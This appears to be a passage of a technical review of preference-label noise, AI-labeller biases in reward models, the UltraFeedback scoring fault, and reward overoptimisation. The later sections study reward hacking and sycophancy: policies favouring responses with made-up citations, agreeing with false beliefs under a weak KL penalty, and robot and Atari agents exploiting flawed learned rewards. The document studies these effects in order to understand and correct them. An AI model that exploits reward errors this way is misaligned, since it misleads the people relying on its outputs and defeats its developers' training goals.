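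Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly doesn't show how people would split on it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found 86% agreement between repeated verdicts from one judge and 76% between different judges. It cites human agreement of 81% on one set of chatbot comparisons and 66% on another. The comparison is rough because the material differed, but a judge can be very consistent on a question that people disagree about.

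A panel of different models gives more varied verdicts than a single model, but those verdicts may not match people's. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight AI judges to compare chatbot responses containing advertising, with ties allowed. Their majority vote matched the human labels 47.9% of the time in one test and 50.4% in another, almost the same as the best single judge. A much smaller model trained on human preferences matched them 50.5% and 55.8% of the time. Counting the panel's votes would measure disagreement among models, but a developer would still need several human labels per pair to know whether people disagree on the same pairs.

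Agreement with a pooled human label can't settle this either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined judges of code summaries and commit messages and found that, when the human raters disagree, comparing AI judges with a pooled label often makes them appear to match or beat people.

### How noisy are the public datasets?

Published noise estimates run from 1% to nearly 50%, partly because they measure different things. The estimates by Pan and colleagues mentioned earlier come from Cleanlab, which flags a label when a model trained on other examples confidently predicts a different one. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and counted the pairs where the models' average score favoured the response the annotator had rejected.

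| Dataset | Who labelled it | Estimated noise | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% | Cleanlab, Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | Cleanlab |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% | Cleanlab |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% | Cleanlab |
| SHP, from Reddit | People | 47.8% | Cleanlab |
| HH-RLHF | People | About 25% | Ten reward models, Wang and colleagues |

In the Cleanlab figures, HelpSteer's human labels have a lower estimated error rate than UltraFeedback's AI labels, so the figures don't show that human labels are always noisier. The two very high rates may come mostly from the method, because Pan and colleagues treated each response separately. That makes sense for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which have a rating for each response, but HH-RLHF records only which of two responses won. A good response can lose to a better one, so a model that sees only the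 losing response will often contradict its label even when the annotator made no mistake.

Agreement rates give another estimate of how many labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If every disagreement came from independent errors at the same rate, about 25% and 16% of labels would be wrong, respectively. The 25% figure closely matches the estimate from the ten reward models, but both methods count labels that reflect unusual tastes as errors.

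In Zhang and colleagues' samples of pairs that annotators disagreed on, mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may have missed, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. That is only 5% to 6% of all pairs in either dataset. The true error rate could be higher, because the samples were small and annotators can all miss the same mistake.

### Lowering or correcting the confidence

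Wang and colleagues tried reversing or smoothing the labels that looked doubtful from the scores of their ten reward models. To check these doubts, they had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 most doubtful pairs, 54% of those whose two responses scored about equally, and 96% of the 500 clearest. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, policies drifted quickly and erratically late in training when the reward model was trained on the original labels, but steadily when it was trained on the changed ones. GPT-4 also judged the policies from the changed labels to be better, especially on harmful prompts. Since GPT-4 both checked the labels and judged the policies, some of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

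Smoothing also helped on the clearest tenth of the pairs, where few labels were likely to be wrong. With hard labels, the training loss on those pairs quickly fell to almost zero and the model learned superficial patterns. In the film-review experiment described earlier, smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO. The two results are compatible because smoothing lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident model but harms one that random errors have already made underconfident.

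Soft labels based on the strength of a preference had mixed results in Afsharrad and colleagues' tests. The method gave the preferred response a probability ranging from 0.65 for the weakest preferences to 0.95 for the strongest. With HelpSteer2, it had the lowest RewardBench accuracy of six methods for two base models and the highest for a third. Because those probabilities were guesses, soft labels taken from the actual share of people who chose each response would be a fairer test.

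Their own method learns from the data how large a reward gap corresponds to each level of preference. Compared with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, it cut errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and the average gap in the wrong direction from 3.8 to 0.5. The second improvement is hard to interpret because the method also keeps rewards on a smaller scale, which shrinks every gap.

Accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained models to predict a probability for each quality rating. On RewardBench, the better version was 90.9% accurate with an ECE of 0.052, compared with 69.6% and 0.267 for the baseline. The paper measured ECE after grouping the ratings into bad, normal and good, so its values aren't comparable with Shen and colleagues'.

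The easiest remedy is to recalibrate the finished model. Platt scaling replaces the model's probability with σ(a × reward gap + b) and chooses a and b to fit held-out labels. If the held-out data includes every pair in both orders, b should be zero, because swapping the responses must turn 70% into 30%. For the invented model at the start of this section, a = 0.5 would turn 96% into 83% and 75% into 63%. The ECE would fall from 0.092 to about 0.02, and accuracy would stay at 66%. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' conversations with chatbots, fits a and b on half of a benchmark and measures the ECE on the other half, because the ECE on the half used for fitting could be misleadingly low.

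The held-out labels have to come from people, preferably as individual choices rather than majority votes. Fitting *a* to AI labels would only match the reward model's confidence to the AI labeller's. Recalibration does little for reinforcement learning, since halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. It mainly helps with decisions that depend on a stated probability, such as when to ask a human.

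Recalibration also can't restore distinctions that the model never learned. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to finished reward models to predict how strongly people preferred a response. The best of these predicted the strength to within one level on 49% of test pairs, compared with 73% when the model learned the thresholds during training.

A single correction for all pairs can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a reward model gives its favoured response a 75% chance of being chosen in every pair. In half the pairs the favoured response is the longer one, and people choose it 55% of the time. In the other half it is the shorter one, and people choose it 95% of the time. The average is 75%, so the ECE is zero and Platt scaling changes nothing, even though the model is off by 20 points in both groups. Testing the two groups separately would reveal these errors.

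## Biases that pass from the AI labeller to the reward model

Sorting test pairs by length can show that a reward model favours long answers, but long answers often contain more information, so the preference may be justified. To isolate a bias, an auditor changes one feature of a response, such as its length, keeps the rest as similar as possible, and checks which version the reward model scores higher. People then choose between the same two versions. If the reward model picks the longer version much more often than people do, it is rewarding length itself.

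Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, audited five features this way: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In one example, the plain answer says exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version says it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The audit compared these two rewrites. This was fairer than comparing the first rewrite with the original, because rewriting also changes things like polish, and the original would not have had those changes. Each feature was tested on 100 questions, and three people judged each pair.

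For each feature, the researchers report skew, which is how often the model prefers the exaggerated version, and "miscalibration", which is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority. "Miscalibration" here does not refer to stated probabilities. Both figures are needed because a model can have the right skew and still conflict with the human majority on many pairs. For example, if people and the model each pick the flattering answer half the time, but independently, they conflict on half the pairs.

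Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across the five features. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure. On structure, the models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so a strong preference isn't necessarily a bias.

Some of the 39.4% comes from noise in the human votes. A model that always picked the consensus answer would still conflict with the majority of three human votes on about 8% of pairs, based on the earlier calculation from expert agreement. People could also answer "tie", which the formula counts as a conflict whenever the model prefers the exaggerated version. Neither noise nor ties seem likely to explain conflict rates above 50%.

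For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference between the two responses with which one won. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the signs matter more than the ratio because they show that people, on average, leaned slightly against the features the model rewarded.

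The same audit tested three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models slightly less often than that. A developer who used these judges to label questions containing an opinion would probably have introduced a bias that the four reward models didn't have. Newer judges may be less biased.

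### Repair with counterexamples

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to exaggerate the feature, and kept the original winner. These pairs need no new labels, since the rewrite shouldn't make the losing response any better. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on these counterexamples and some ordinary chatbot comparisons.

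The average conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Conflicts fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Each counterexample teaches the reward model to score a feature lower, but these models hadn't been overrating lists or flattery. It makes sense to audit the reward model first and add counterexamples only for features it overrates.

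### Who labelled the audited models' data

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the biases to the responses that humans chose in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the jargon won 54.4% of the time. However, people made few of these labels. All four reward models learned from a public collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, put together from existing datasets:

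| Source | Pairs | Who chose the winner |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| Four Magpie datasets | 59,539 | ArmoRM, a reward model |

The human share is 17%. The audited models used a later version without about 5,000 of the Magpie pairs, which raises it to about 18%.

Even 18% overstates the human contribution. The labels in WildGuardMix apply to single prompts and responses, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues turned them into pairs by ranking a refusal above a compliant answer if the prompt is harmful and below it if the prompt is benign. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. HelpSteer2, about 9% of the data, is therefore the only source in which people rated the helpfulness of both responses.

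The audit is therefore evidence about reward models trained mostly on AI labels, and it can't show that human annotators caused the biases. It also doesn't prove that the AI labels caused them, because about half of the Magpie pairs are maths problems, where numbered steps may be a real improvement. Counting how often lists and jargon win in each source dataset would be an easy way to find out more, but the published analysis pools the datasets.

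ArmoRM seems to have had at least one bias, as it often scored responses by Llama 3 8B higher than those by much larger Llama models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspected a rating bias and lowered the 8B model's scores by hand before choosing which pairs to keep. This bias couldn't have determined any of the labels, because both responses in a Magpie pair come from the same model.

### Later audits

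An AI labeller can also prefer a bad response because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this an error and give the example of a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36. A judge is biased when something irrelevant, such as a made-up citation, changes its choice.

Zhou and colleagues found substantial biases both in reward models and in language models used as judges. Their benchmark covers 12 biases and starts from human-labelled pairs. It measures bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the irrelevant feature was added. Suppose a judge is right on 400 of 500 pairs, and adding fake citations makes it wrong on 60 of those 400. The bias rate is then 15%, and the 100 original mistakes don't count. Separating bias from ordinary error matters when choosing a remedy, because a more knowledgeable labeller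 should make fewer errors but may be just as easily swayed by fake citations.

Both of these audits can find only biases that someone listed in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest which features of a response led a reward model to score it above the other response in a pair. It tests each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

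For the three reward models tested, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions and 38% to 48% of the specially trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests. Plausible explanations of a reward model's choices are evidently often wrong, so it is worth testing them before basing a repair on them. A feature that passes both tests isn't necessarily a bias, because people might like it too.

### Sycophancy in constitution-guided labels

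An AI labeller may have a bias even when its constitution tells it to avoid that bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

They turned the constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in the experiments. Three models took part: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each one wrote candidate responses, scored them on every criterion, and ranked the same responses under the constitution. The researchers then fitted a reward that predicts the ranking from the scores:

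reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

A positive weight means that, when the other scores are equal, responses with more of that behaviour rank higher.

Sycophancy is hard to detect in a single response because agreeing with a user may be an honest judgment. The grader compared each response with new ones generated from the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. A response got a higher sycophancy score if its assessment differed from the assessment in the new responses.

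The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings therefore favoured a behaviour its instructions discouraged. All three models had the same constitution, so the difference came from the models, though not necessarily from their rankings alone, because each model also wrote and scored its own responses. A weight can also reflect related behaviours. If Gemma tends to rank warm responses higher, and the 89 scores measure warmth poorly, the weight on sycophancy could include some of that preference.

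Because the reward is a list of weights, the researchers could see the problem and penalise sycophancy more heavily. They asked the trained models to rate a text out of five after the user said they liked it, and again after the user said they disliked it. The heavier penalty made the two ratings much closer for all three models. It also worked for arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. As a more general safeguard, Gaebler and colleagues suggest fitting the reward so that undesirable behaviours can't have positive weights.

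### What happens as more labels are biased

Gaebler and colleagues also added increasing amounts of bias to preference labels. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. If a label favoured the job that went against the gender stereotype, they reversed it with probability q. If the original labels were evenly split, for example, the stereotypical job would win 60% of the labels at q = 0.2.

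The researchers trained ordinary neural reward models on these labels and used them to select responses for fine-tuning a policy. As q rose, the policies recommended stereotypical jobs substantially more often. Their film recommendations also became more stereotypical, although the biased labels were only about jobs. A developer who checks for bias only in the subject of the biased labels could therefore miss some of it.

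Policies trained with the weighted criteria changed little. One criterion measured whether the model treated men and women differently, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the reward had almost no way to express the stereotype. It would also miss any legitimate preference that the criteria left out. The researchers selected responses from a fixed set instead of using reinforcement learning, so the policy could not learn to exploit weaknesses in the criteria.

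### Labellers that favour their relatives

An AI judge may prefer its own writing, a bias called self-preference. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a less obvious version, in which the judge favours a model trained on data from the judge or a related model.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a smaller "student" model was fine-tuned on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score for a pair of students starts with each student's win rate when the judge is the model whose answers it was trained on. It measures how far that rate exceeds the student's average win rate across the pair's two judges, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average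 is 50%, so the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The final score is the mean of the two students' percentages.

For students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the sources of training data, the scores were:

| What the student learned from | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| The source's answers | The source itself | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model trained on the source's answers | The original source | 19.3% to 22.3% |
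| The source's answers | A model from the same series | 8.9% |
| The source's answers | An older series by the same company | 2.8% |
| The source's preference labels, with DPO | The source itself | 5.2% |
| A few of the source's answers in the prompt | The source itself | −2.7% |

Preference labels passed on much less of the judge's taste than written answers did. This may be because a label only records a choice between existing responses, while a written answer is a direct example of how the source writes. If the win rates are symmetrical, a score of 5.2% means each judge gives its own student about 53% of the wins instead of 50%. The two benchmarks had 500 and 805 questions, so an effect that small could be partly chance.

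The scores also depend on which judges are compared. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was close to zero for both kinds of student tested, while every pair that included Gemini scored above 16%. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. The score measures differences between two judges, so it would not detect a bias that they share.

The judges don't appear to recognise their own students' answers, as they identified them about as well as they would have by guessing. The answers do contain traces of their source, because a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test with GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

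Li, Sun and colleagues also varied the share of AI-written answers in the fine-tuning data from 10% to 70%, with people writing the rest. Leakage rose with the share of AI text, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. The researchers didn't repeat the test with preference labels, but the mixture formula predicts the same pattern for them. The DB-DPO experiments varied the share of trusted labels, with biases built into the AI labellers, but they measured win rates rather than how much of each bias reached the policy.

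An AI labeller can favour its own model family only if the two responses differ in how closely they resemble that family's writing. Sampling both responses from the same model, as in Magpie, removes most of that difference. Evaluation can still be biased, because a judge related to the labeller can make the trained policy look better than it is. This may have happened in the DB-DPO tests.

Human labels can correct some of the favouritism. Li, Sun and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that response more often than it wrongly preferred the other one, by 17.8 points. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points, while instructing GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not reduce it (18.3).

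### Preferences already in the base model

A reward model can have a bias that did not come from its labellers, because it starts as a language model that already has preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

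Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even when the same developer had used the same preference data for both.

The difference already existed in the language models. Christian and colleagues used the formula behind DPO to calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, giving more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 words and symbols, and "Love" ranked second to last.

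The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. They also used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and around 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove it.

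That figure won't apply to every model. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

Few preference labels concern whether freedom is better than love, so the data may have barely changed this difference. Length varies in nearly every pair, so labels should have much more influence on a length bias. Because the study didn't ask people the same questions, it shows that the two base models lead to different values, but not which one is closer to people's.

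An auditor who finds a bias in a single reward model can't tell whether it came from the labels or the base model. Training two base models on the same labels helps to separate these causes. If only one of the reward models has the bias, it probably came from the base model. If both have it, it more likely came from the labels, though the base models could share the bias too. Bharadwaj and colleagues had two Gemma models and two Llama models trained on the same data, which would have allowed this comparison, but their main results average over all four.

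The causes are harder to separate when a model labels its own training data, as in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, because any preference in the base model can affect both the labels and the starting point for training.

### The UltraFeedback scoring fault

Labels can also be wrong because of a fault in the software that records them. UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used sets of AI labels, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 rated every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also wrote a critique with an overall score.

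The developers of Zephyr 7B, a popular open chatbot, used the overall score to make preference pairs. The highest-scoring response became the winner, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the loser.

In November 2023 the data company Argilla sorted the winning responses by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, many had a score of 10 but a very negative critique. The bug report *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) explains that scores of 1 or less had turned into high ones. Argilla had found about 2,000 problem examples by then.

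If each of these false scores came from a different prompt, they would affect about 3% of the dataset. Reward models can survive random flip rates of 30% or more, but these errors weren't random. A false score of 10 usually makes the worst response the winner over one that is probably better. GPT-4 had judged these responses correctly, so a better labeller wouldn't have prevented the errors.

Checking a random sample against human labels might not have revealed the pattern either. A sample of 100 pairs would contain about three of these errors, which would be easy to overlook among the twenty or more ordinary disagreements between people and an AI labeller. Argilla found it by looking at the extremes and reading the critiques.

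Argilla then built a new version of the dataset that picks winners by the average of the four ratings. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that this changed the winner for around 30,000 of 63,000 prompts. Most of these changes must come from the different scoring rule rather than from faulty labels, which shows how much the labels depend on a choice that is easy to overlook. *Helpful or Safe?* similarly points out that reducing four ratings to one verdict means deciding which quality takes priority when helpfulness conflicts with safety.

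Argilla trained a model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe and the new pairs. On AlpacaEval, an automatic chatbot test, Notus scored 91.4% and Zephyr 90.6%. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. AlpacaEval has about 800 questions, so the 0.8-point difference is within the margin of error. Either the fault did little harm or these tests couldn't detect it. The scoring rule changed at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the fault's effect.

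The fault could spread because developers reuse both the data and the rule for turning it into pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses the paired dataset made for Zephyr. Some users of UltraFeedback would have avoided the fault. For example, *UltraFeedback* (2023) trained one version of its reward model on the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score. Two models "trained on UltraFeedback" can therefore have learned from quite different labels, so developers need to know the version and the scoring rule to tell whether the fault affects a given model.

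## Which label errors a trained model comes to exploit

The UltraFeedback fault may have affected only about 3% of prompts, and it barely showed in the chatbot test results. A rare error can matter much more when a developer trains a policy heavily against the reward model, because training favours the highest-scoring responses and overrated responses are concentrated among them.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses contain a made-up citation, and the reward model has learned from its AI labeller to overrate these responses. The responses with made-up citations all score in the top 4%, where they make up half of the responses at every score level.

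| Responses to choose from | Chance that the winner is from the top 4% | Chance that the winner has a made-up citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 15% | 8% |
| 16 | 48% | 24% |
| 64 | 93% | 46% |

An accuracy test could easily miss this error. Only about 4% of random pairs compare a response with a made-up citation to one without. If people prefer the response with the citation in 30% of those pairs, a reward model that always prefers it is right 30% of the time, while one that always rejects it is right 70% of the time. The difference lowers overall accuracy by 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 3 points in a test with 1,000 pairs.

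Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the policy's responses that score no higher than it does. With n = 64, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile becomes a twelfth as likely. Errors therefore matter mainly on responses that score near the top.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. The ideal policy weights responses by exp(reward/τ), so a few very high scores count for more as the penalty weight τ falls. Suppose a user holds a false belief and the policy starts out agreeing half the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% score 4, perhaps because they are unusually warm. Agreement scores lower on average than correction, but the trained policy agrees 44% of the time with τ = 2, 58% with τ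 = 1, and 95% with τ = 0.5. A developer who tested only τ = 2 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

### How far a set of labels can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the number of labels limits useful training. They followed Gao and colleagues' method, using a large reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses and training much smaller reward models on those labels. They then used each small model to choose one of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any n.

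This peak grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. Under this law, going from 30,000 labels to 300,000 adds about 11% less to the peak than going from 3,000 to 30,000. A curve proportional to the number of labels, or to its square root, fits much worse. For the smallest reward model, the logarithm without the square root fits about as well.

Their theory explains the shape. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

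σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of labels, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may lower the true reward. Doubling the labels therefore justifies raising K by at most about 0.7. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, that means choosing from about twice as many responses.

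A developer without a true reward can find the peak only by having people judge the policy's responses at several points during training.

Gao and colleagues had fitted curves to the whole rise and fall. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors outweigh that rise. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before the true reward fell. More labels also helped, but the pattern was less regular.

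A KL penalty made training settle at a shorter distance from the initial model but did not improve the true reward at any given distance, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

DPO policies can overoptimise even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

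### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from familiar responses. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths the data doesn't cover. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind caused most of the decline they saw. Random noise alone would not cause a decline. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the two have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward, so the policy improves less than its score suggests but never gets worse.

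Experiments with random label errors mostly fit this account. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the researchers swapped up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on the resulting data, and used each model to choose among up to 64 responses. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen responses. The more labels they had swapped, the smaller the gain in these scores, and at 50% the choices were neither better nor worse than random.

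The highest score each reward model gave rose with n, even for the model trained with 50% of its labels swapped. This was inevitable because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 32, whatever the scores measure. So a rising reward is not evidence that a policy is improving.

Random label errors can introduce a bias. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, possibly because length varies in nearly every pair and so remains detectable when noise hides subtler qualities. A policy could then learn to exploit length even though no labeller had become more biased towards it.

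It also matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Yet in Aouad and colleagues' noisy test, 33.6% of the labels were wrong, presumably mostly on close pairs, and the peak reward still grew in the same way. This is probably because their errors were random. Even on the closest pairs, the correct label was at least as likely as the wrong one, so the errors could average out. The swapping experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, so swapping the close pairs amounted to a consistent bias.

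Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how badly an accurate reward model can fail. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robots, with labels computed from the true reward, then trained policies against them:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
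|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. In the training data, moving in that direction also brought the spoon closer to the mouth. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the same movement takes it farther away but still earns reward, and the policy learned to move the spoon behind the person's head.

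These failures happened without any wrong labels. When the researchers simulated people who sometimes choose the worse example, the policies did much worse, while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. In one set of tests, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding more data with the same error rate seemed to make the policy worse. The damage was large when the reward model's inputs also included irrelevant features, such as the angles of the robot's joints. The reward models were small networks with at most a few dozen inputs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language. The pattern is still worrying for anyone who chooses a mixture of labels by its accuracy on held-out pairs.

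Pan and colleagues flipped some labels in a safety dataset, trained reward models with and without their noise filter, and then used those reward models to train language model policies with reinforcement learning. For a policy based on Qwen2.5 7B, the filter raised the AI-judged safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. They attribute the lower scores without the filter to exploitation of the reward model. But they compare only finished policies, so a weaker training signal could explain the results equally well.

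### Labels that go stale

A label becomes stale when the policy no longer writes the kind of response that the labeller compared. In the earlier example of made-up citations, suppose an AI labelled 10,000 random pairs of the original policy's responses. In about 390 of these pairs, only one response has a made-up citation, and the AI chose that response 90% of the time. The developer can now afford 2,000 human labels, and people choose the response with the made-up citation 30% of the time.

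If the developer spends these labels on more pairs from the original policy, only about 80 of them will be relevant to the problem. By the earlier mixture formula, the reward model's probability of preferring the made-up citation falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If people instead compare the responses that won best-of-64, nearly half of which have a made-up citation, about 1,000 labels will be relevant. The probability then falls to 0.47, so the reward model no longer favours the citation. Training has already found the biased pairs, which earlier placement rules had to find using uncertain signals.

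Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a close equivalent of this comparison with nine video games. In their usual method, an agent's reward model learned from 6,800 comparisons of short clips. The first 500 showed the agent's early play, and the rest showed its play as training went on. They also froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it. Both agents' reward models had learned from the same number of labels, but the second agent's labels all described another agent's play.

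The frozen reward model was never significantly better, and in three games it was much worse. The new agents found behaviour that the model scored highly but that lowered their game score. When labels arrived throughout training, this happened only temporarily, because the annotator could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common. Most of these labels came from a program with access to the game score, so they had none of the errors that people make.

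Fresh labels don't always work. In a test they call preliminary, Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons involving the latest policy's behaviour, then updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model was still accurate on test pairs, but the policy still performed badly. The tasks, the inputs and the amount of training between rounds all differed from those in the video games, so it isn't clear why fresh labels worked in one case and not the other.

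Gao and colleagues' formula roughly predicts that if a developer of a language model covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, with a new reward model for each, the true reward will be higher by β × d × log k. Going from one round to four adds about 1.4 × β × d, and going from four to eight adds another 0.7 × β × d. The gain comes only from reducing the errors that grow with distance. The prediction, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

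*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes correcting the reward model for the difference between the labelled responses and the policy's current ones. Like DIPO's reweighting, this correction is cheaper than collecting new labels, but it can't help if the policy has learned a trick that appears in none of the old pairs.

### Errors that people make too

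New human labels correct an error only if the labelers notice it. If they chose the made-up citation 60% of the time, no number of human labels would teach the reward model to score it lower.

Ibarz and colleagues also compared labels from human contractors with the program's labels. The human labels gave better results in one game and similar results in most, but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the clips. When the researchers added random mistakes at that rate to the program's labels, results got much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge.

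In Breakout and Pong, the harm came from a consistent preference. The annotator favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored. The agent could then gain reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Each game had only one run with human labels, but the mechanism is clear enough, and it is the same one by which an AI labeller's preference for citations produces a policy that fabricates them.

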